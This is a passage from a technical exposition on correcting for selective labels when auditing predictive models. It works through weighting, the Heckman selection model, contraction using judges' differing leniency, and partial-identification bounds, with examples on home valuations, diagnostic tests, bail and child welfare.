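For the city, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 7,143, so the effective sample size is 140. The 200 sales are about as informative as 140 homes drawn at random. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the errors, but the homes with large weights are in the district where errors vary more, so the true figure is about 131. A 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 20% to 36%, compared with 14% to 24% for the uncorrected one. The wider interval still depends on both assumptions being true.

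*weightflow* (2026), which documents a survey-weighting package, also reports an R-indicator, equal to one minus twice the standard deviation of the selection probabilities. It is 1 when every case is equally likely to have a label, and 0.76 for the city. The R-indicator measures how unequal selection was but not how much this biased the error rate, because the bias also depends on whether errors differ between the groups.

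A few very large weights can dominate an estimate. If the city had 100 pre-1920 riverside flats and only one sold, that sale would have a weight of 100. The estimated citywide overvaluation rate would differ by 10 percentage points depending on whether the model overvalued that flat.

Kang and Schafer showed in a simulation how badly this can fail. The true population mean was 210, but only half the cases had a recorded outcome, and their mean was 200. The analyst saw distorted versions of the four relevant features, so the obvious models were wrong even though they appeared to fit well. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) over 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases each.

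| | Both models right | Only outcome model right | Only selection model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 1.8 | 12.1 | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| Outcome model alone | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Doubly robust | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 157.2 |

Without correction, the estimate would be off by about 10. The doubly robust method did well whenever either model was right, but when both were slightly wrong, it was far worse than no correction. A few samples with enormous weights caused most of that error. The method's median error in that case was 5.3, better than no correction but worse than the 1.2 from the outcome model alone.

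The outcome model did well partly because the features predicted the outcome strongly. A model's errors are usually harder to predict, so the methods may rank differently in an audit. Kang and Schafer's advice about large weights still applies. They treat large weights as a sign that the selection model may be wrong, and suggest capping them or grouping cases into five strata by estimated selection probability. When the selection model was wrong, grouping cut the typical error from 12.1 to 3.2. They advise against deleting the cases with large weights, because those cases most resemble the unlabelled ones.

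An auditor can check the weights by comparing the weighted sales with the population. District A accounts for 30% of the city's sales before weighting and 60% afterwards, which matches its share of the population. The weighted sales should also match the population on every other recorded feature, including those the auditor left out of the selection model. Sarig and colleagues recommend leaving out features that are unrelated to the outcome, because they make the weights more variable without reducing bias.

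If none of the 100 riverside flats had sold, no weight could represent them. Dividing the weighted error count by all 1,000 homes would treat the flats as free of error, while dividing it by the sum of the weights would ignore them. Merging the flats with a similar stratum assumes that the two have the same error rate, and an error model would have to extrapolate from other homes. The auditor can instead report a rate for the other 900 homes and state that it excludes the flats.

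### Verification bias in medical tests

Doctors usually send patients for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, because a cheaper test came back positive. If researchers judge the cheaper test only on patients who had the definitive test, they will overestimate its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). This error is called verification bias. Begg and Greenes correct for it by post-stratifying on the cheaper test's result.

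Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 patients screened for cancer by imaging.

| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer among biopsied | Estimated cancer among all | Estimated no cancer among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 350 |

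Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal images, and p₊ and p₋ the shares of biopsied patients in each group who have cancer. Then:

Sensitivity = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋)

Specificity = n₋(1 − p₋) / (n₊(1 − p₊) + n₋(1 − p₋))

Among biopsied patients, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. After correction, sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, so imaging is worse at finding cancer and better at recognizing healthy patients than it seemed from the biopsied patients alone.

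Positive predictive value, the share of abnormal images that indicate cancer, is 67% with or without the correction. In Corbin and colleagues' simulations where selection depended on the correct answer, sensitivity held steady but positive predictive value changed. So which measures an auditor can trust depends on what drove selection.

The correction is unstable when few patients with normal results have cancer. In the example, each of the five cancers found among biopsied patients with normal images stands for 10 patients. With two such cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test with a corrected sensitivity of 100%. None of the verified patients had a missed cancer, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. In their simulation of 5,000 patients, of whom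 10% had the definitive test, the corrected AUROC was right on average but about as imprecise as an estimate from 100 patients who all had the test.

A prostate screening study has almost no overlap. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who had an MRI scan, an ultrasound and a blood test. Men with any positive result were advised to have a biopsy. The correction raised the estimated specificity of MRI from 50.7% to 78.9% and left its sensitivity at about 88%.

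Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged something on his scan. Day and colleagues consider this enough for the method to apply. But that one biopsy, which found no significant cancer, had to represent all 221 men. If it had found significant cancer, the estimated number of cancers would have risen from 18 to 239, and the sensitivity of MRI would have dropped to about 7%. The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the same patients, so they can't reflect this possibility. The higher specificity is still believable because significant cancer is probably rare among men with three negative tests, but a single biopsy is little evidence of that.

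### When the model chooses its own test cases

The audited model's score often influences which cases get labels. For example, an insurer may investigate the claims its fraud model rates as suspicious. The auditor then needs to adjust for the score, but that alone may not be enough. Suppose the home valuation model values 200 homes in each of the city's districts at about the same amount, and the districts' sales and error rates are as before. The sales in this value band are 20 homes from District A, with 8 errors, and 70 from District B, with 7. The error rate among the sold homes is 15 out of 90, or 17%, while the true rate for all homes in the band is 25%. The auditor would have to adjust for district as well.

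If only cases above a cut-off get labels, there is no overlap below it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme example in which the deployed model accepts only one kind of case and every accepted case turns out positive. The records then contain no negative cases, and a model retrained on them can end up arbitrarily far from one trained on complete labels.

Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, measured how selecting cases with a cut-off changes the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's sensitivity against its specificity at every threshold. The area under this curve is the AUROC. In a simulation, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.830 on a random sample but 0.719 on the half of the cases that it had scored highest. The classifier was the same in both tests, but the second excluded its low-scoring cases, which are mostly negative and easy to tell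 from the positives.

Cook found a larger fall in AUROC with real data on 4,898 white wines. A classifier predicted which wines experts would rate as good. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the full test set but 0.60 on the half it scored highest, treated as if the experts had tasted only those wines.

Selecting cases with a different classifier can make the measured AUROC too high or too low. In one simulation, the selecting classifier was accurate and unrelated to the one under test, and the AUROC rose from 0.830 to 0.936. About three-quarters of the selected cases were positive, and the negatives mostly had low scores from the tested classifier, which made the two groups easy to separate. When the selecting classifier also relied partly on the tested classifier's score, the AUROC fell to 0.683.

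Weighting can't fix a strict cut-off, so Cook's correction assumes that the classifier's score and each case's underlying tendency to be positive follow a joint normal distribution. It estimates their correlation and the share of positives from the labelled cases, then draws the implied curve for the whole population. For the wine data this gave 0.81, close to the true 0.83, even though the scores were visibly not normal. That is encouraging, but a real audit would have no labels below the cut-off to check the assumed distribution against.

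### Using experts' agreement to fill gaps

Experts sometimes leave a kind of case unlabelled because they all consider the answer obvious. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses that agreement as a substitute for the missing labels. Its data come from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome is whether the child was placed outside the home within two years, and the data record it only for investigated reports.

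The researchers first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, which are on record for every call. If a call had less than a 5% predicted chance of investigation, they accepted the workers' judgement and labelled the call as having no placement. They then applied inverse-probability weights to correct for the remaining selection.

On the real data, this made little difference to measured performance because workers rarely dismissed a type of call so consistently. The researchers also built a partly artificial version of the data in which workers correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on the investigated calls in this version did badly on the dismissed ones, and the failure was visible only after the researchers filled in the missing labels. Because they had built the data so that the workers were right, the experiment shows only that the method can reveal a hidden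 failure when that is true.

Apparent agreement among workers may also come from one person. If one worker handles most night calls, a model can confidently predict the decisions on those calls even though they mostly reflect that worker's judgment. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. It fills in a label only when the prediction doesn't depend heavily on one or a few workers.

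Both versions assume that experts who agree are correct, which the data can't confirm. If workers dismissed nearly every call from one neighbourhood out of shared prejudice, the method would record all of those children as safe. If the prejudice were milder and workers still investigated some of the calls, their decisions would be too hard to predict for the method to fill in labels from them. An audit could also become circular, because a model trained to imitate the call workers would look accurate on any case where the answers came from their decisions.

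Auditors can limit this problem by reporting results separately for cases with observed outcomes and cases with filled-in outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It applies the usual accuracy measures to patients with known outcomes. For the others, it compares the model's predictions with experts' judgements of what would have happened, and treats those judgements as informed guesses.

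## Correcting for selection on unrecorded information

Weighting raised the estimated share of overvalued homes in the imaginary city from 19% to 28%, but it assumed that sold and unsold homes in the same district differ only by chance. If owners in District A mostly sell after renovating, and the city keeps no record of renovations, 28% is wrong too. The Heckman selection model is meant to correct for this by estimating how closely the unrecorded influences on selection are related to the outcome. Where people decide which cases get labels, an auditor can instead use differences in how those people decide. For example, some judges release more defendants than others.

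### The Heckman selection model

The economist James Heckman developed the model in the 1970s and applied it to women's employment. Wages are on record only for women who have jobs, and the pay a woman expects affects whether she takes one, as Winship and Mare explain in *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (1992). In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman treated the problem as a regression with a missing variable. If an analyst can calculate that variable and add it to the regression, ordinary regression methods work.

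For homes, the model has two equations:

Log price: p = βX + ε

Selection: S = 1 if γZ + η > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

βX is a weighted sum of the recorded features that affect price, and γZ is a weighted sum of those that affect whether a home sells. Everything unrecorded goes into ε and η. The model assumes that these two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where ε has standard deviation σ and η has standard deviation 1. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded things that make a home more likely to sell also tend to raise its price, as a renovation might.

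The average log price of sold homes is then:

E[p | X, Z, S = 1] = βX + ρσ × φ(γZ) / Φ(γZ)

Φ(γZ) is the chance that the home sells, and φ(γZ) is the height of the normal curve at the same point. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is φ(γZ) divided by Φ(γZ). The correction term, ρσλ, is how much selection raises the average log price of sold homes above the average for all homes with the same features.

Suppose a home has a 20% chance of selling. Then γZ is −0.84, the curve's height there is 0.28, and λ is 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40. If ρ is 0.3 and σ is 0.25, the correction term is 0.3 × 0.25 × 1.40 = 0.105, so sold homes of this kind fetch about 11% more than the whole group would. Unsold homes have an 80% chance of not selling, so their correction uses −0.28 / 0.80 = −0.35 in place of λ, which puts their average 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.026 below that of the whole group.

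The gap between sold and unsold homes is therefore 0.131 in logs. A valuation model that matched sale prices on average would overvalue the unsold homes by about 14%, and a ratio study would not detect this error.

The size of the shift depends on how rare a sale is. The table keeps ρσ at 0.075, as in the example.

| Chance of selling | Inverse Mills ratio | Shift in sold homes' average log price |
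|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.155 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.132 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.105 |
| 35% | 1.06 | 0.079 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.015 |

This can create a false pattern across districts. In District A, where homes are cheaper, 10% of homes sell, compared with 35% in District B. If a model valued every type of home correctly on average, the typical ratio among sold homes would be about 0.88 in District A and 0.92 in District B, so the model would look slightly progressive. If owners instead sold mostly when they had run out of money for repairs, ρ would be negative. With ρ at −0.3, the ratios would be about 1.14 and 1.08, and the same model would look regressive.

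### Why the model needs a variable that affects only selection

Analysts usually estimate the model in two steps. First they take all homes, sold and unsold, and fit a probit regression, which uses the normal curve to predict whether each home sells. This gives a value of λ for each home. Then they regress the log prices of the sold homes on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and βX estimates the average log price for all homes with those features. An auditor can compare that estimate with the audited model's value for every home in the city.

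The second step can fail if the same features appear in both equations. Suppose the only recorded feature is the district. Then λ is 1.75 for every home in District A and 1.06 for every home in District B, and the regression can't separate the effect of the district on prices from the effect of selection. With more detailed features the analyst will get an answer, but only because λ is slightly curved. The answer depends on the assumption that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check for unsold homes.

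The remedy is a variable that affects whether a home sells but not its price. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because the analyst excludes the variable from the price equation. Suppose that owners who bought recently rarely move again, so that their homes have a 5% chance of selling, while otherwise similar homes with longer-standing owners have a 20% chance. If how long the owner has been there has no effect on price, any difference between the two groups' sale prices must come from selection. If the recently bought homes sell for 0.05 more in logs, then:

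ρσ = 0.05 / (2.063 − 1.400) = 0.075

An owner who bought a home recently needs an unusually strong reason to sell it. If such reasons are related to price, homes that sell despite being unlikely to will have unusual prices.

Variables that predict selection but are otherwise unrelated to the outcome are hard to find. Pace and Zhu (2019), in *The influence of house, seller, and locational factors*, modelled which homes sold around Las Vegas and in Maricopa County, Arizona, from 2006 to 2010. Property characteristics alone gave a pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well the model explains who sells, of under 1%. Adding mortgage and location data raised it to over 23%. Mortgage data could therefore be useful in the selection equation, but they may not be a valid exclusion, because an owner who struggles with a mortgage may also neglect repairs, and then the mortgage is related to price as well.

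### What selection does to house prices

House-price indices have the same problem as ratio studies, because they use sold homes to represent all homes. Jud and Seaks (1994), in *Sample Selection Bias in Estimating Housing Sales Prices*, applied Heckman's procedure and found that selection significantly affected estimates of price growth. Gatzlaff and Haurin (1998), in *Sample selection and biases in local house value indices*, studied Miami from 1971 to 1991 and concluded that indices built only from sold homes could be substantially biased. *Do Housing Transactions Provide Misleading Evidence about the Course of Housing Values?* used every house sale in Sweden from 1981 to 1993, tried several selection models, and found a substantial effect with each.

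Korteweg and Sorensen (2012), in *Estimating Loan-to-Value and Foreclosure Behavior*, doubt that the standard Heckman model suits house prices. They list several studies that used it, including one by Jud and Seaks and Hwang and Quigley's (2004) *Selectivity, Quality Adjustment and Mean Reversion in the Measurement of House Values*. The standard model treats each missing price as independent of the others, but a home's value this quarter is close to its value last quarter. The absence of a sale is also informative. If homes that have gained value are more likely to sell, a quarter with few sales suggests that prices are falling.

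Korteweg and Sorensen estimated a price for every home in every quarter, including quarters when it did not sell. Their data cover 68,700 single-family homes in Alameda County, California, each of which sold at least twice between 1988 and 2008. In their model, a home's price follows the local market plus random movements of its own, and the chance of a sale depends on the current price, the mortgage, and the time since the last sale.

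Researchers wanted to know how many homes were "underwater", meaning the owner owed more than the home was worth. The simple method estimates each home's value by updating its last sale price with a local price index.

| Method | Share of homes underwater, end of period |
|---|---|
| Last price updated with an index | 20% |
| Allowing individual prices to move apart | 30% |
| Also correcting for selection | 28% to 37% |

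Most of the change from the simple method's 20% estimate comes from allowing individual home prices to depart from the index, not from correcting for selection. The simple method assumes that every home follows the index exactly, but individual prices had an annual volatility of 28%. Correcting for selection then moved the estimate by between −2 and +7 points, depending on the version of the model. In one version, the relationship between mortgage debt and the chance of sale reversed in the last period, and so did the direction of the correction.

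Selection had less effect on the long-run price index. With prices in early 2000 set to 100, the uncorrected index ended at about 155. The corrected versions that treated foreclosures separately ended between about 140 and 170. Homes that gain value slowly take longer to sell, but they bring the index back towards the average when they sell.

Later sales provided a test of the correction. As more data arrive, the standard index for a given quarter usually falls, because the first sales to appear are not typical. After three more years of data, the median revision was about −13% for the standard index and −8% for the corrected one, so the correction removed a good part of the bias but not all. An auditor whose missing labels eventually arrive, such as a lender with loans still outstanding, could run a similar test.

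The weakest part of the study is the exclusion restriction, which relies on the time since a home's last sale. Korteweg and Sorensen argue that if price changes are unpredictable, how long an owner has held a home can't affect its next price change. Investors who buy, renovate and resell within months are an obvious exception. The researchers excluded homes whose recorded characteristics had changed, but a new kitchen might not be in the records. They also report very similar results without this variable and take that as a sign that the distributional assumptions identify the model reasonably well, but it could equally mean that those assumptions produced the results even when the variable was included.

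Some of the selection bias in price indices comes from recorded characteristics and can be corrected without a Heckman model. *Selection bias in housing price indexes* (2023) corrected only for recorded characteristics and found that selection had significantly exaggerated the ups and downs of Florida's house prices between 2002 and 2020.

### How researchers misuse the correction

Criminologists often study the length of prison sentences, which exist only for offenders whom a judge sends to prison. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in *Criminology* that used some form of the Heckman correction. Few showed clear signs of applying it properly.

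| Part of the method | Articles out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Used a probit in the first step | 5 |
| Clearly used the inverse Mills ratio | 3 |
| Reported a variable that affects only selection | 4 |
| Discussed corrected standard errors | 0 |

Many of the articles put the predicted probability of selection into the second regression instead of λ. The two are not interchangeable, because λ falls by 0.36 when the probability rises from 10% to 20% but by only 0.16 when it rises from 80% to 90%. Bushway and colleagues say that using a logit instead of a probit matters less, unless selection is nearly certain or very unlikely. In their own analysis, ordinary standard errors were 10% to 30% too small, which makes results look more significant than they are. Standard software now avoids these mistakes.

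Software can't fix a missing exclusion restriction. Without one, λ is nearly a linear function of the other features, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. In two sentencing studies, the correlation between λ and the severity of the crime was 0.9 or more, and the models could be estimated only by leaving severity out of the sentence equation. This omission is a serious drawback because severity is one of the main reasons for a long sentence.

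Bushway and colleagues cite work by Stolzenberg and Relles showing that the uncorrected estimate may be the better choice in such cases. It is biased, but the corrected estimate can vary so much from sample to sample that it is likely to be further from the truth. Researchers often compare the two and conclude that selection is harmless if they agree, but this reasoning works only if the correction is valid.

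Many audit outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a loan defaults or whether a valuation is more than 10% too high, which makes Heckman's method harder to apply. Its second step is a linear regression, and adding λ to a logit or probit is not a valid substitute. The usual alternative is a bivariate probit, which models selection and the outcome together, but it is hard to estimate without a variable that affects only selection. In one study of traffic stops, it produced no result because there was no such variable. For valuations, the auditor can avoid the problem by modelling log price, which is continuous, and then calculating the valuation errors.

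The method can still be useful. Winship and Mare describe research on whether scores in the SAT, an American university admissions test, predict graduation. The scores predict little within individual colleges, where students have already been through several rounds of selection. When Manski and Wise modelled those rounds together with graduation, they found that the scores were a strong predictor. Winship and Mare still advise researchers to state their assumptions and report results from several methods, because a selection model's results depend on how accurately it describes the selection process.

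### Using outside knowledge instead

Balachandar and colleagues propose a different source of information for the breast cancer records described earlier. In their model, a woman's risk score is r = βX + U, where U is the unrecorded part. Her chance of having a mammogram depends on αr + δX. The number α measures how strongly testing follows risk, and δ captures everything else that affects testing, such as a rule that invites all women over a certain age. If the outcome is continuous, U is normal with standard deviation σ, and testing follows a probit, this is the Heckman model written another way, with:

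ρ = ασ / √(1 + α²σ²)

For example, if α is 1.26 and σ is 0.25, ρ is 0.3. Selection is stronger when doctors and patients follow unrecorded signs of risk more closely.

Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints to the model. The prevalence constraint fixes the average outcome for the whole population, here a published breast cancer rate of 2%. The expertise constraint assumes that at least one feature affects testing only through risk. Their example is height. If tall women have a somewhat higher risk of cancer, and nobody books a mammogram because of height itself, then comparing height's effect on testing with its effect on risk reveals α. Heckman's method instead needs a variable that affects testing but not cancer.

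The researchers tested the constraints on 200 artificial datasets. Each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and accurate, although the expertise constraint did not improve the accuracy of the estimate of how much the unrecorded part matters. They generated the data from the same model they then fitted, so both constraints were true by design. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a false constraint would harm the estimates.

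On the real records, the model without the prevalence constraint predicted that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so a younger woman who has a mammogram often has a particular reason for it, and the youngest tested women are at unusually high risk for their age. The constraint corrected the error by preventing the model from applying that high risk to young women who had no mammogram.

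The researchers checked the estimates for untested women using the subset who came back for a later visit. Of those in the top fifth by estimated risk, 4.1% were diagnosed during follow-up, compared with 1.6% in the bottom fifth. The figures for tested women in the main study were 6.0% and 1.8%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups. This is good evidence that the model can rank untested women about as well as tested ones, but weaker evidence about their level of risk, because the women who came back were older by then and may not have been typical of the untested.

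The model's estimates of unrecorded risk also tracked family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had withheld from it. Family history was twice as common among women in the top fifth of estimated unrecorded risk as among those in the bottom fifth (15.6% against 7.5%). An auditor can check a model the same way, by withholding one recorded feature that probably influenced selection and seeing whether the model's estimates of unrecorded risk track it.

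### Contraction

In bail cases, the judge affects which defendants are released and may affect nothing else. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient and strict judges see a similar mix of defendants, but lenient judges release more of them and so produce more labels. Contraction, the method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses this difference in leniency to compare a model's decisions with judges' decisions, even when the judges acted on unrecorded information.

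Suppose the most lenient judge in a court hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 162 miss a hearing or commit a new offence. The auditor wants to know what would happen if the model chose which 70% of defendants to release.

The auditor ranks the 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk and treats the riskiest 200 as detained. This leaves 700 released, which is 70% of the original 1,000 cases. Suppose 90 of the 162 cases of misconduct were among those 200. The auditor then compares the remaining 72 with the record of judges who release 70% of defendants.

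| | Most lenient judge | Model, after contraction | Judge who releases 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Misconduct | 162 | 72 | 98 |
| Misconduct among those released | 18% | 10% | 14% |

At the same release rate, the model's choices lead to 27% less misconduct. The calculation uses only observed outcomes, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

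Contraction can make a release policy stricter than the most lenient judge's, but not more lenient. It is also imprecise because it uses only one judge's cases. With 72 cases of misconduct among 700 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 56 to 88.

The model's result under contraction also depends partly on the judge, who had already detained 100 people. If some of them had made threats in court that the records don't mention, a model working alone might have released them and done worse than its result in the table. It might have done better if the judge had detained harmless people. With 100 cases out of 1,000, the difference is probably modest, but if the most lenient judge had detained 400, the result would depend heavily on that judge's choices.

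*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) compares judges with an algorithm that predicts crime by released defendants, using the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges, among other strategies. In a policy simulation, following the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve such gains while jailing a significantly smaller percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics. Results from a national dataset were similar.

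Both headline figures involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they rely on estimates of how those people would have behaved. Those estimates matter more when the simulated policy differs more from what lenient judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may also have aims besides preventing crime in general, such as preventing particular crimes or avoiding racial inequity. But the researchers also found evidence of plain error when they trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. Judges seemed to be treating irrelevant details of cases as informative.

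### Extrapolating to full release

Contraction shows whether a model would make better decisions than judges, but an audit may also need the rate of misconduct among all defendants, including those whom no judge would release. Suppose four judges with randomly assigned cases release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% of those they release commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by 2 points for every 10-point rise in the release rate. If this trend stays linear, a judge who released everyone would see a misconduct rate of 20%, which is the rate for all defendants.

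The table shows what the straight line assumes about the people in the gap.

| Release rate | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants | Rate among the 10 extra people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 7.2 | |
| 70% | 14% | 9.8 | 26% |
| 80% | 16% | 12.8 | 30% |
| 90% | 18% | 16.2 | 34% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 20% | 20.0 | 38% |

The last 10 defendants in every 100 would have a misconduct rate of 38%, only slightly higher than the group before them. That may be too low if even the most lenient judge refuses to release them. A bivariate probit with suitable parameter values fits the four judges almost as well, to within 0.3 percentage points, but it gives a rate of about 51% for the last 10 and about 21.3% for the population. An auditor could not choose between the two curves from four judges' records alone. The disagreement is small here because the most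 lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. Without any assumption about the curve, the population rate could be anywhere from 16.2% to 26.2%. If the most lenient judge released only 60%, the range would be 7.2% to 47.2%, and the choice of curve would matter far more.

An auditor can extrapolate a model's error rate in the same way, by plotting its error rate among the defendants each judge released. Researchers have also used this kind of extrapolation to estimate racial disparities in bail decisions.

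The method requires cases to be randomly assigned to judges. If the court sends violent cases to its strictest judges, the lenient judges' defendants will be safer, and the line will be too flat. The auditor can partly check for this by comparing the recorded features of all defendants, jailed and released, across judges.

The judges must also affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also set looser conditions, such as fewer check-ins, their released defendants may misbehave more for that reason, which would make the line too steep.

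Finally, the judges must assess risk in comparable ways. In the simplest case, they all rank defendants from safest to riskiest in the same order and differ only in how much risk they accept. Real judges disagree about individual cases, which does little harm if skill is unrelated to leniency. But suppose the judge who releases 90% of defendants is also the best at spotting risk, and 16% of those released commit misconduct instead of 18%. The best-fitting straight line would then give a population rate of 18% instead of 20%, although the defendants are the same.

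Comparing misconduct per 100 defendants across judges provides a partial check. If a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would and some others, this number can't fall as the release rate rises, except by chance. A fall would show that the judges rank defendants differently. But the check would miss the skilled judge, whose figure of 14.4 per 100 is still higher than the 12.8 of the judge who releases 80%.

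## Setting bounds when selection cannot be modelled

The Heckman model needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, and contraction needs decision-makers who differ in leniency. Many audits have neither. The auditor can still report the range of error rates consistent with the data and a stated assumption, an approach econometricians call partial identification. More people will accept a weaker assumption, but it gives a wider range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

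### Bounds without assumptions

The simplest range, which Manski proposed in 1989, assumes nothing about the missing labels. In the imaginary city, the model overvalued 38 of the 200 sold homes by more than 10%. If it overvalued none of the 800 unsold homes, the citywide rate is 38 out of 1,000, or 3.8%. If it overvalued all of them, the rate is 838 out of 1,000, or 83.8%. In symbols:

E[L | S = 1] · P(S = 1) ≤ E[L] ≤ E[L | S = 1] · P(S = 1) + P(S = 0)

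The width of the range always equals the unlabelled share, here 80 percentage points.

| | District A | District B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Sold homes overvalued by more than 10% | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Unsold homes | 540 | 260 | 800 |
| Lowest possible rate | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Highest possible rate | 94.0% | 68.5% | 83.8% |

The rate in District A minus the rate in District B could be anywhere from −64.5 points (4.0 − 68.5) to +90.5 points (94.0 − 3.5). Among sold homes, the rate is four times as high in District A, but we can't tell which district has the higher rate overall without an assumption about the unsold homes.

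Some measures have no useful range. The average valuation error in dollars has no upper or lower limit unless the auditor can set limits on what an unsold home might be worth. The median assessment ratio can be bounded only if more than half of the homes sold. If 80% sold, the median for all homes must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the sold homes' ratios, but if only 20% sold, it could take any value.

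Averages of ratings are easier to bound because the scale has a minimum and a maximum. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses AI-generated measurements as extra information about missing answers. For ratings from 1 to M, it starts from a range of width (M − 1) × the share of ratings that are missing. If 80% of customers leave no rating on a five-star scale, the average could lie anywhere in a range 3.2 stars wide.

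### Limiting how far unsold homes can differ

Few people would believe that the model overvalued every unsold home. An auditor might instead assume that, in each district, the model overvalued unsold homes at between two-thirds and one and a half times the rate for sold homes.

| | District A | District B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate among sold homes | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Possible rate among unsold homes | 26.7% to 60% | 6.7% to 15% | 20.2% to 45.4% |
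| Possible rate among all homes | 28.0% to 58.0% | 7.8% to 13.3% | 19.9% to 40.1% |

The citywide range is now about 20 points wide instead of 80, and it contains the 28% estimate from weighting. District A's rate is now at least 14.8 points higher than District B's.

The factor of 1.5 is a sensitivity parameter, which sets how strong the assumption is. If we call this factor Γ (gamma) and set the limits at 1/Γ and Γ, the citywide rate lies between 3.8 + 24.2/Γ and 3.8 + 24.2Γ percent. Unsold homes would add 24.2 percentage points to the citywide rate if they had the same rates as sold homes in their districts. The formula works up to Γ = 2.5, where the highest possible rate among District A's unsold homes reaches 100 percent.

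### Finding where a conclusion reverses

The auditor can also work backwards from a conclusion to the smallest Γ that could overturn it.

| Conclusion | Γ at which it could fail | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model overvalued more than 25% of the city's homes | 1.14 | In each district, the unsold rate is 12% lower than the sold rate |
| The citywide rate is higher than the 19% among sold homes | 1.59 | In each district, the unsold rate is 37% lower than the sold rate |
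| District A's rate is higher than District B's | 2.39 | The unsold rate is 17% in District A and 24% in District B |

The comparison between districts is the hardest to overturn because the sales would have to overstate the problem in District A and understate it in District B.

To judge whether a given Γ is plausible, the auditor can leave out a recorded feature and see how much the sold and unsold rates then differ. Without the district, the auditor would see a rate of 19% among all sold homes. If sold and unsold homes in each district have equal rates, the rate among all unsold homes is 242 out of 800, or 30%, which is 1.59 times as high. An unrecorded feature as important as the district could therefore push the unsold rate outside the limit of 1.5. If renovations might matter that much, the auditor should use a wider limit.

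Choosing the limit after seeing which one supports the preferred conclusion would defeat the purpose of setting bounds. It is safer to fix the limit in advance, or to report the range for several values of Γ.

### Getting a limit from other data

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes two ways to derive bounds from data. One uses a proxy outcome, which is related to the missing outcome and recorded for every case. For example, a mortgage lender may know whether a rejected applicant later defaulted on a credit card.

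In the city, the proxy could be an independent estimate of every home's value. Suppose that for 90% of sold homes, the estimate and the sale price agree on whether the model overvalued the home by more than 10%. If the estimates indicate overvaluation that large for 30% of unsold homes, and are also right for 90% of them, the true rate among unsold homes is between 20% and 40%. The citywide rate is then between 19.8% and 35.8%. But estimates derived from sale prices may well be less reliable for unsold homes, which would make this range too narrow.

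The other source of limits is variation between decision-makers. For each of the four judges described earlier, the records give a range for the misconduct rate that the judge's defendants would have if the court released all of them. This range requires no assumptions. If the court assigned cases at random, all four judges' defendants have the same underlying rate, so it must lie in all four ranges. Manski calls the overlap an intersection bound. If the ranges didn't overlap, and chance could not explain it, the assumption of random assignment would be false.

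### Assuming only a direction

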